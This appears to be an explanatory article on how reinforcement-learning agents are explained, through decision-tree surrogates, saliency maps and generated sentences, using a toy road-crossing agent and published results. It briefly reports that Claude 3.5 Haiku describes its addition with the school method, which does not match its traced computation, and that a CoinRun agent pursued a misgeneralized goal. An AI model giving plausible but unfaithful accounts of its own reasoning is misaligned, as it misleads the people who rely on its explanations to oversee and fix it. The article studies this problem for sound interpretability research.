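# How learning agents explain their own actions: rules, saliency maps and generated sentences

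## What it means for an agent to explain an action

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of learning agents understandable to people. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a video game, a controller that steers a car, or a language model that picks the next tool to use. The rules by which a learning agent chooses come from training, not from engineers. They are spread over the numerical weights of a neural network, often millions of them, and nobody can read the reason for a particular action off those numbers. Researchers have tried to answer "why did you do that?" with if-then rules, usually in the form of a decision tree; with saliency maps, which score each part of the input by its importance for the action; and with sentences that a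 neural network writes.

People want explanations for different purposes. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) lists four: to justify a decision to those who must trust it, to find faults, to improve the system, and to learn from a program that outperforms people, as chess programs do. A false explanation can serve the first purpose well, since people will trust a convincing story whether or not it is true. It is useless for the other three because, for example, an engineer who believes it will try to repair a fault that the agent does not have.

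### From observation to action

OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the usual terms. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and the observation is the description the agent receives, which may be incomplete. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions or action probabilities. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how good the current state is, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts for 8.1.

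The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now. An agent that has learned good Q-values can take the action with the largest one. Many policies don't use Q-values. Instead, the last layer of the network outputs a raw score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Unlike a Q-value, a logit is not a prediction. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities.

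A constructed example is small enough to check by hand. An agent stands at the edge of a road. It observes the gap to the nearest car (1 to 6 cells), the car's speed (1 to 3) and whether a coin is visible (1 if so, 0 if not). It can go or wait. The logit for waiting is always 0, and the logit for going is

gap − 2 × speed + 0.5 × coin.

The agent goes only if the logit for going is above 0, which is the logit for waiting. If the gap is 3, the speed is 2 and a coin is visible, the logit for going is 3 − 4 + 0.5 = −0.5. Softmax then gives going a probability of e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^0) = 0.61 / 1.61 = 0.38 and waiting a probability of 0.62, so the agent waits.

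The whole policy covers only 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 situations. No real policy is so small, but here anyone can check an explanation against the formula. The coin always pushes towards going, but only weakly. Gap minus twice the speed is a whole number, so an extra half point changes the action only where the gap is exactly twice the speed.

### One action or the whole policy, built in or added afterwards

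A local explanation covers a single action, such as the answer to "Why did you wait just now?" The question "How does this agent cross roads?" calls for a global explanation, which describes the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, adds a target between the two, a particular sequence of actions. A complete global description contains the local answers, since one can look up the case at hand. But someone who knows exactly why the agent waited at gap 3 and speed 2 may still not know what it does when no coin is in sight and the car is six cells away.

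Methods also differ in whether the policy is readable by design or explained after training. An intrinsic explanation needs no extra step, because people can follow the policy itself. *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees and policies written as programs as examples, and notes that such methods limit the model's complexity to structures of this kind. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a policy that people can't read. One common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the policy, and explain the surrogate instead.

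Saulières counts ten works in which a decision tree is the agent's policy and seventeen in which a decision tree imitates an opaque policy. The two kinds of tree may look identical, but only the first picks the agent's actions. Intrinsic methods, in which the policy itself serves as the explanation, therefore have an obvious advantage, though not an automatic one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

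### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the action. They imagine a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation describes how the program reached its forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than an explanation the judge would have dismissed.

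An agent's explanation can be clear and convincing without describing how the agent reached its answer. Anthropic traced the internal computation of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when the model adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation is clear, its arithmetic is correct, and most readers would accept it, but it doesn't match what the tracing found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without such examples to copy. The evidence is limited because,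 by Anthropic's account, the tracing captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts.

An explanation can also be accurate but unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns systems that put a network's internal activity into words, from which a second component must reconstruct that activity. Such a system could develop a private code that preserves the activity perfectly but that no person can read. The plausibility of an explanation also depends on the listener. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung trouble who lives near a waste incinerator. A listener who knows his address needs to hear that burning waste releases particles that reach deep into the lungs, while a listener who knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives. Both explanations are true, but each would tell the other listener nothing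 new.

People therefore can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because people perform better with it. For example, a program could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the program decides.

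Fidelity is the share of situations in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the policy. It is easier to measure, and so easy to overrate. In the road-crossing example, the rule "go if the gap is more than twice the speed" agrees with the agent in 33 of the 36 situations, a fidelity of 92%, yet it leaves out the coin. Even perfect fidelity would not show that a surrogate reasons as the agent does. Changing the coin's weight in the formula from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the agent's action the same in all 36 situations, because no whole number lies between the two weights. A table listing the action for each situation would also match the agent every time, without any arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity as a measure of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The road-crossing agent is a counterexample.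 Low fidelity still counts against a surrogate, because a model that would have gone cannot explain why the agent waited.

No simplified explanation matches a complicated policy on every input, and a critic can nearly always find an input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

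### The intervention test

If reading an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful, researchers can run an intervention test. They change one supposed cause and check whether the action or the explanation changes as predicted.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Anyone watching the trained agent would have said that it runs right to get the coin, and that explanation would have fit every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

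That left at least two explanations, that the agent runs towards the wall and that it simply runs right. Both predict the same behavior on ordinary levels, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. This ruled out the first explanation and was consistent with the second. Alongside its policy, the agent had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an explanation based on it would have named the wall as the goal. That explanation would have described a real part of the agent but not the part that chooses its moves, which is the policy.

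The value of such a test depends on how the experimenter makes the change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish altering the pixels of a game's picture from altering the state of the game. Painting over the coin's pixels leaves the coin in the game and produces a picture the game would never draw, so the network may react to the odd picture more than to the missing coin. They prefer to change the game state and let the game redraw the screen. This can still alter more than the experimenter intended, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention. If the experimenter removes the coin on the road by loading another scene in which the car is also further away, they can't tell whether the missing coin changed the agent's action. The experimenter can also change the network's internal representations. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's representation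 of Texas with that of California, its answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness for systems that explain themselves through a test that changes one factor in the input. The new explanation is faithful if it mentions that factor when the decision changed and leaves it out when the decision stayed the same. For example, at gap 4 and speed 2 the agent goes when there is a coin and waits when there is none, so its explanation after the coin is added or removed has to mention the coin. At gap 3 and speed 2 the agent waits either way, so "I waited because the coin looked like a trap" is unfaithful.

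Even in this small case, whether an input "mattered" can depend on what the experimenter measures. Removing the coin at gap 3 does not change the action, but it raises the probability of waiting from 0.62 to 0.73. A second difficulty is that each of two causes can be enough on its own to produce the action. At gap 1 and speed 3 with no coin, the logit for going is −5. The agent still waits if the gap widens to 6, or if the car instead slows to 1. No change to a single input alters the action, so an experimenter who changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither the gap nor the speed affected it.

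Some researchers ask instead whether an explanation helps people to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer predicts a model's output on a nearby input, with and without the model's explanation. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires generality, which means the explanation also tells a person what the model would do on other inputs, and precision, which means the model then does it. For example, someone who learns that the agent waited because the car was too close for its speed should predict, correctly, that the agent would go at gap 6 and speed 2. Prediction is still a stand-in, as the table with 36 rows predicts every action perfectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that all tests of this kind are stand-ins that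 rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary by task and model.

### Three answers for one wait

To explain the wait at gap 3, speed 2 and coin 1, a decision tree would return the rule on the branch that covers that situation. The rule might be "if the gap is at most 3 and the speed is at least 2, wait", which happens to be true of all twelve situations it covers.

A saliency map would give each input a score. If the score is the change in the logit when that input moves by one, the speed gets 2, the gap gets 1 and the coin gets 0.5. The map ranks the inputs but does not show at what gap the agent would have gone.

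A sentence-writing model would produce something like "I waited because the car was close and coming fast." If the model learned from people's explanations, the sentence is a rationale: it justifies the action as a person would and is not meant to report the agent's computation. A language model that controls the agent might write the same words before the agent moves, in which case they are stated reasoning, or text that is supposed to give the reason for the action. The words fit the formula here, but a model that never had access to the formula could also have produced them.

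## Decision trees and if-then rules

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action. The first test, at the root, might be whether the gap is below 4. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. A person can follow the path by hand, so trees are an obvious choice of surrogate for a policy that nobody can read.

### From records to rules

The simplest way to get a tree is to run the policy, record each situation and the action the policy chose, and fit a tree to the records. A standard fitting algorithm, CART, tries the possible thresholds on every input and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's records with action k. The index is 0 when every record has the same action and 0.5 when two actions each account for half the records.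 CART then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a size limit or finds no useful split.

The road-crossing agent goes in 15 of its 36 situations and waits in 21, which gives a Gini index of 0.49. A split on whether the gap is below 4 brings the average for the two groups down to 0.36, and no other first split does as well. A split on the coin only brings it down to 0.47. With a limit of three leaves, CART next splits the situations with a gap of 4 or more by speed, and stops. Each path from root to leaf becomes a rule when one joins its tests with "and":

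| Rule | Situations covered | Agent does the same |
|---|---|---|
| If the gap is below 4, wait | 18 | 15 |
| If the gap is 4 or more and the speed is 1 or 2, go | 12 | 11 |
| If the gap is 4 or more and the speed is 3, wait | 6 | 5 |

The tree matches the agent in 31 of the 36 situations, a fidelity of 86%. When the gap is 4, the speed is 2 and a coin is in view, the agent goes, as the tree's second rule predicts. Without the coin, the agent's logit for going drops from 0.5 to 0 and the agent waits, but the same rule still predicts that it will go. The rule therefore fails the intervention test even in a situation where tree and agent agree, because it doesn't mention the coin that decided the agent's action.

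The tree leaves out the coin because the coin decides the action at only three combinations of gap and speed. A split on it sorts very few records, so a small tree will use its leaves for other splits. The first branch leaves out speed in the same way. At gap 3 and speed 2, the tree explains the agent's action only by the gap being below 4, yet if the car slows to speed 1, the agent goes.

A fidelity figure like this 86% average is also hard to interpret without knowing which situations it covers. The tree is right in only three of the six situations where the gap is exactly twice the speed, which are the closest to the boundary between going and waiting. It is right in 28 of the other thirty. The average also depends on the traffic. If all gaps are equally common and a coin is in view half the time, the tree's fidelity would be 92% on a road where every car moves at speed 3 and 75% on a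 road where every car moves at speed 1.

A bigger tree, with eleven leaves and the coin tested first, removes all five errors and matches the agent everywhere. But its rules can include conditions that the action did not depend on. At gap 1 and speed 3 with a coin in view, the path reads "coin visible, speed 3, gap below 6: wait", although the agent would have waited without the coin too. The conditions on a path are together enough for the action, but the path does not show that each one was needed, however well the tree fits.

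### Letting the tree act

CART had records of all 36 situations of the road-crossing agent. In a real task, the records cover only the situations that the original policy reaches, and a tree that copies it imperfectly will soon reach others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how one mistake can lead the copy into such unrecorded situations, where it makes more mistakes. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the original policy visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

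Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the original policy, record situations and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Look up the action that the original policy would have taken in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier records and fit a new copy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best on validation.

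In step 2 the copy chooses the actions, but the original policy still supplies the action recorded for each situation. The records therefore include situations that the copy's mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues also allow the original policy to take some of the actions in early rounds, when a poor copy would reach situations that no later copy will see. In their experiments, the plain version, where the original policy acts only in the first round, often did best. With DAgger, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, not T². So does the total cost, as long as the original policy could recover quickly from the copy's mistakes.

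DAgger trains the tree on what the original policy would do in states that policy may never reach, so some of the tree's rules describe behaviour that nobody will observe in the agent.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, argue that this wastes leaves, because a wrong action in some situations costs almost nothing and in others ends the game. Their algorithm, VIPER, follows the DAgger loop but changes what CART sees. Before each fit it redraws the records at random, with the chance of drawing situation s proportional to

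V(s) − min Q(s,a).

V(s) is the total future reward the original policy expects from s if it chooses its own actions, and min Q(s,a) is the Q-value of the worst action available there. The difference is the most reward that a single wrong choice could lose. Suppose that at gap 1 and speed 3 waiting is worth 8 and going is worth −92, while at gap 6 and speed 1 going is worth 10 and waiting 9. The weights are 100 and 1, so VIPER draws a record of the first situation a hundred times as often as a record of the second. VIPER can compute this worst-case loss before building the tree, and so leave CART unchanged, because it depends only on the situation. The exact loss would also depend on which action the tree picks.

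Bastani and colleagues illustrate the point with a corridor. The largest reward, T, lies through a side exit near the left end, and a reward smaller by less than 1 lies at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A copy that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum. The first copy has higher fidelity, but the second earns more reward and is the better controller. The second would still be an absurd explanation of the original policy, since it gives the wrong direction at nearly every step.

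In practice, the weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, the original policy was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the screen image, and it won every game 21 to 0. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that also won every game 21 to 0. Trees from plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For an average score of 20, VIPER's tree needed 127 nodes and DAgger's needed 3,459.

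This work aimed to verify controllers, meaning to prove that they have some property, and the simple structure of trees makes this easier. Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could shift before the Pong tree's action changed, taking under three seconds for each of five game positions. For a neural network trained on the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

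They also built a toy version of Pong in which the paddle faces a wall, and VIPER extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 trial games. An automated solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others that nobody could check for. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and used the solver to prove that the repaired tree never loses. This makes the tree a good replacement for the network, but an engineer who used the first tree to explain the network would have diagnosed a fault that the network does not have.

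VIPER's weighting can make this worse for the reader of an explanation. When the original policy has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. For the road-crossing agent, the weight is then the absolute value of the logit for going. Gap 1 and speed 3 without a coin gets a weight of 5. Gap 4 and speed 2 gets 0.5 with the coin and 0 without it, so VIPER never samples the case without it. With these weights, the three-leaf tree's five errors add up to 3.5 out of a total of 70, which raises its fidelity from 86% to 95%. This weighting is reasonable if errors in near-ties lose little reward, but near-ties are exactly the situations in which the coin decides the agent's action.

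### Trees that choose the actions

If the tree itself picks the actions, its rules are the ones the agent follows. Copying an existing policy into a tree also limits how well the resulting controller can perform. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the original policy well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that, even where copying works, VIPER does not find the best trade-off between a tree's size and its performance.

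Training a tree by trial and error is awkward, however, because its tests send each situation either left or right and so can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way a neural network's weights can. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that grows the tree during training. The tree starts as a single leaf that stores a Q-value for each action. Each leaf also keeps estimates for several possible splits, including how often the agent would visit each side and the Q-values there. The algorithm makes a split only if the expected gain in reward, weighted by how often the agent reaches that leaf, exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split is made, then returns to its starting value.

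Roth and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over ten trials, their trees averaged 20.2 nodes and a reward of −18.59 per episode. An older method, which splits a leaf whenever the history of its Q-values seems to mix two different cases, produced 194.2 nodes and a reward of −75.73. When the researchers limited the older method to about 20 nodes, its reward fell to about −103. They could also tune their own method to produce trees of only 7 nodes with a reward of −27.20, but in one of the ten trials it failed to learn a good policy. The published comparison covers only this environment, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

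A split made in this way is permanent, even if it turns out to be a bad one. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which refits the whole tree in every round. The current tree, whose leaves hold action probabilities, acts for 10,000 steps. The algorithm estimates which actions turned out better than expected, shifts the probabilities a little towards them, and fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if the training objective improves. In the final tree, each leaf takes its most probable action. A neural network helps to estimate values during training but does not choose actions afterwards.

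With trees limited to 16 leaves, DTPO averaged 493.75 on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and VIPER averaged 367.10. The deep Q-network that VIPER imitated averaged only 305.57, so VIPER was learning from a weak policy. VIPER did better on a pendulum task, scoring −207.49 against −628.49 for DTPO. Vos and Verwer call the two methods competitive across their 17 environments, which seems fair. Training a tree directly removes the dependence on a good original policy, but it does not reliably produce a better tree.

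The certain benefit of such a tree is that its rules are exact. Each rule lists the test results that selected the action, and there is no separate network for it to describe inaccurately. The rule can still include conditions that made no difference, such as the coin test at the root of the eleven-leaf tree. It also does not explain why training produced that rule. Even if the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had followed the exact rule "if the way is clear, run right", the rule would not show what the designers had wanted the agent to learn.

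### Slanted boundaries and continuous actions

The trees so far test one input at a time, so their boundaries can only run parallel to the axes. The road-crossing agent's boundary is slanted, since the gap it needs grows with the speed, and an ordinary tree has to approximate the slope with a series of steps. An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of inputs, so for this agent it needs only one test and two leaves instead of eleven. The agent goes if gap − 2 × speed + 0.5 × coin is above 0, and otherwise waits.

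*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses oblique splits to explain agents whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to push a cart. Each leaf holds a linear formula that computes the action from the inputs. An ordinary leaf holds one fixed action, so a tree would need many of them to represent a smooth change in force.

ORCAID first runs the network and groups the situations it visits into clusters. It then draws new situations at random around the cluster centres, so that those where the agent spends a lot of time do not dominate the data, and uses the network to label each with an action. To find a split, it tries many random slanted boundaries, keeps the one that leaves the smallest error after fitting a formula on each side, and refines it if the error is still too large. It then drops inputs that barely reduce the error and merges neighbouring regions that one formula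 can serve. These steps all run inside a DAgger loop.

On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the result was two rules. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. The car did as well with these rules as with the original network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure a model's size by counting the coefficients and conditions a reader has to take in, and this model has a size of 16.

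They tested nine control tasks, with three networks per task and three surrogates per network, and measured each surrogate's reward over 1,000 episodes. In nearly every task, ORCAID kept at least as much of the network's reward as the other methods did. Ordinary trees and RuleFit, an older rule-learning method, sometimes kept less than 75% of it. Cubist, another rule learner with linear formulas, came closest to ORCAID. It did slightly better on the running robot Half Cheetah, but the difference was not significant, and its models were consistently larger. The ordinary trees were also trained with the DAgger loop but without VIPER's weighting, so the experiment did not compare ORCAID with VIPER itself.

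With continuous actions, a surrogate almost never produces exactly the same number as the network, so the share of matching actions is useless as a measure of fidelity. The researchers used the mean squared difference between the two actions instead. ORCAID and Cubist had the lowest errors, but a lower error did not always mean a higher reward, because small differences at each step add up over an episode and lead the surrogate into different states from the network.

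In a further experiment, the researchers mirrored a rule, so that what the agent did on one side of the track applied on the other, and let the mirrored rule override the network there. If the reward rose, the network had been handling one side worse than the other. On the Swimmer task, 61% of attempts with ORCAID's rules produced an improvement, the largest being 4.2%. This is better evidence that the rules are useful than the readability ratings, which came from six language models that scored the rules on fifteen questions. Their scores mostly favored ORCAID, but no human readers took part, and nobody has shown that the scores reflect how well people can follow the rules.

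Oblique rules are also harder to read. A person at the kerb can see whether "the gap is below 4", but needs arithmetic to check whether "gap minus twice the speed plus half the coin is above 0". Dropping weak inputs also brings back the earlier problem. Without the coin, the road-crossing rule is shorter but fails the coin test again.

### How small a tree has to be

The tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes. Each test has two outcomes, so 385 of those nodes are leaves, and each leaf corresponds to one rule. For Half Cheetah, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes, or 4,879 rules, and its reward of 4,014 was still slightly below the network's 4,189. People are unlikely to read that many rules. Roth and colleagues recall an early chess program that explained itself fully through a decision tree, but chess experts had difficulty understanding the tree. This is hardest for someone who wants to understand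 the whole policy. Someone who asks about one move needs to follow only one path, but some paths in a tree with 385 leaves contain at least nine tests.

Pruning removes parts of a finished tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, first copied neural networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Even before pruning, the trees nearly matched the networks only on simple tasks. They scored 488 against the network's 500 on CartPole, but 5,023 against 8,898 on the harder Half Cheetah. Ringer and Tokic then compared three ways to shrink the trees. One cuts every branch at a maximum depth, and another turns a node into a leaf once its Gini index is low enough.

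The third, which did best in most environments, runs the tree and counts how often the agent visits each node. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes, runs the tree again and keeps the change only if the reward has not dropped too far. If it has, the algorithm halves the batch and tries each half. The check on reward is essential, since a rarely visited node may hold the rule for an emergency. Their results on a lunar landing task, where the network earned 262, show how uneven the trade can be:

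| Leaves | Average reward | Spread (±) | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned more than the one with 116. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes improves a tree by removing branches that fit quirks of the training records. However, differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable because the spreads are so wide. On CartPole, pruning reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss.

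The method selects edits to the tree by reward, without checking whether the tree still agrees with the network. The more the edits improve the tree's reward, the less reason there is to think that it still describes the network it came from. The pruned tree is therefore best understood as a new policy that people can read and deploy. How readable it is is still unknown, because the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability. A larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure inputs, and Ringer and Tokic leave this question to future user studies.

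Decision trees give readable rules only when their inputs are familiar quantities, which many agents don't have. The Pong tree used the position and velocity of the ball and the position and movement of the paddle, which the researchers had extracted from the screen images beforehand. A tree over raw images would produce rules about the brightness of individual pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to extracted quantities acceptable for safety-critical systems, where proofs need named quantities anyway. But it limits what the tree can explain, because the network received the whole image, while the tree's rules can refer only to those quantities. If the network had reacted to the score display, no rule about the ball and paddle could have revealed it.

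### Rules with a purpose

A rule gives the conditions under which the agent acts but not the action's purpose. People tend to include both in their explanations. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a study in which 30 participants watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of what they saw. Many of the explanations referred to a later action that the current one makes possible, as in building barracks to train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The later action, B, is the "distal" action.

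The distal method combines three models. The first is a small decision tree fitted to the agent's recorded actions, with no more leaves than the agent has actions. The second is a causal graph of the game, showing which quantities each action influences and how those quantities lead to reward. The third is a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences step by step and predicts the distal action from the preceding situations and actions.

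To answer "why did you do that?", the method keeps only the tests on the tree's path whose quantities also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In the paper's example, the path tests the number of the agent's units and the number of its barracks, and the filter keeps only one of these. The method then adds the goal at the end of the chain and the predicted distal action, if that action belongs to the same chain. A fixed template turns these parts into a sentence, whereas later systems use a language model. The result is something like "There are fewer units than the best number, 18, so it is better to train a marine, which enables an attack, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings."

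The sentence is built from three separate models, although it reads as a single plan. If the causal graph gives a condition no role, the filter may delete it even though the tree tested it. The paper criticises earlier explanations that relied on the causal graph alone, because they tell people why an action would be a good idea and not why the agent chose it. The tree is meant to fix this, but it does so only to the extent that it matches the agent. It predicted 97.4% of the agent's actions in StarCraft and 96.8% on CartPole, but only 72.8% on a lunar landing task and 68.0% on a two-legged walking robot. For almost a third of the walker's actions, the explanation would therefore come from a tree that predicted a different action. Removing the limit on the tree's size raised the walker figure only to 69.3%.

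The user study had 90 participants and three StarCraft scenarios. Each participant saw one scenario with no explanation, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with distal explanations, in varying combinations. They watched the agent, asked why and why-not questions, and then answered four questions about new situations. They had to say what the agent would do next in the first two scenarios, and what they would do next themselves in the third, where they built something together with the agent.

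| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 0.38 | 0.50 or 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Building together | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The scores are shares of correct answers, and the paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they beat causal explanations by a statistically significant margin only in the third. Participants in that scenario also gave them the top rating for completeness twice as often as causal explanations (40% against 20%). Participants there can choose a helpful move if they know which action the agent is preparing for, and the extra clause in a distal explanation gives them that information. In the other two scenarios, which tested whether people could predict the agent, the advantage of distal over causal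 explanations could be due to chance.

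## Saliency by changing the input, including LIME

A picture that marks the pixels that mattered can be more useful than a rule about the brightness of single pixels. To make one, researchers alter one part of the input, run the policy again and score that part by how much the output changes. The scores for all the parts form a saliency map. The method needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any agent. Each score measures the effect of an intervention, and its meaning depends on what replaces the original input and which output the researchers compare.

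### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Around a chosen point, they replace the frame I with

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the point and fades to 0 around it. A ball near the point turns into a smudge, so the network gets a less exact position for it. Earlier work on photographs had pasted in a grey square instead. Greydanus and colleagues objected that a square brings its own colour and edges, and might, for instance, make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant.

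The score for the point is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u is the list of the policy's logits. One takes the change in each action's logit, squares it, adds up the squares and halves the sum. The researchers did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Their agents also had a critic, and for this they drew a separate map from half the squared change in its value estimate. The separation matters, because a critic can favour something that plays no part in the policy's choice, as it did with the wall in CoinRun.

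A drawback of using logits is that, with two actions, a blur that raised both logits by 2 would score 4 without making either action more likely. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits for visual reasons, because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

One of their agents beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this one predictable opponent. That may be right, but the blur affects only the current frame, and the network also has a memory of earlier frames. A low score for the ball means the agent did not need a sharp image of it in that frame, but the agent may still have used the ball's earlier positions. Atrey and colleagues,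 who tested claims of this kind, consider saliency maps better for exploring an agent than for explaining it.

A more convincing result comes from a test where the researchers knew what the maps should show. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely move, while control agents got random pixels there. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by how they played, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. When 31 students watched two Breakout agents, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This was an easy test, though, because the pixels were in one place and were enough to determine the move.

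### Removing one object

A bright region does not tell a reader which of the things in it mattered. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore remove whole objects. Their program finds the objects by sliding a small picture of each kind across the screen, then paints over one of them with the background colour. The object's score is

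w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a),

where a is the chosen action, s the original screen and s₀ the screen without the object. The score keeps its sign, unlike the squared score for blurring. A positive score marks an object that raises the expected reward, such as a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative score marks one that lowers it, such as a ghost. The cost is also modest, at two runs of the network per object.

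In a test of these maps, forty people watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man. After each clip, half saw the last three frames as screenshots and half saw object saliency maps of the same frames, and then they predicted the agent's next move. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The comparison put the maps at a disadvantage, because the map group couldn't see the maze walls or identify the objects. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, whereas 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets.

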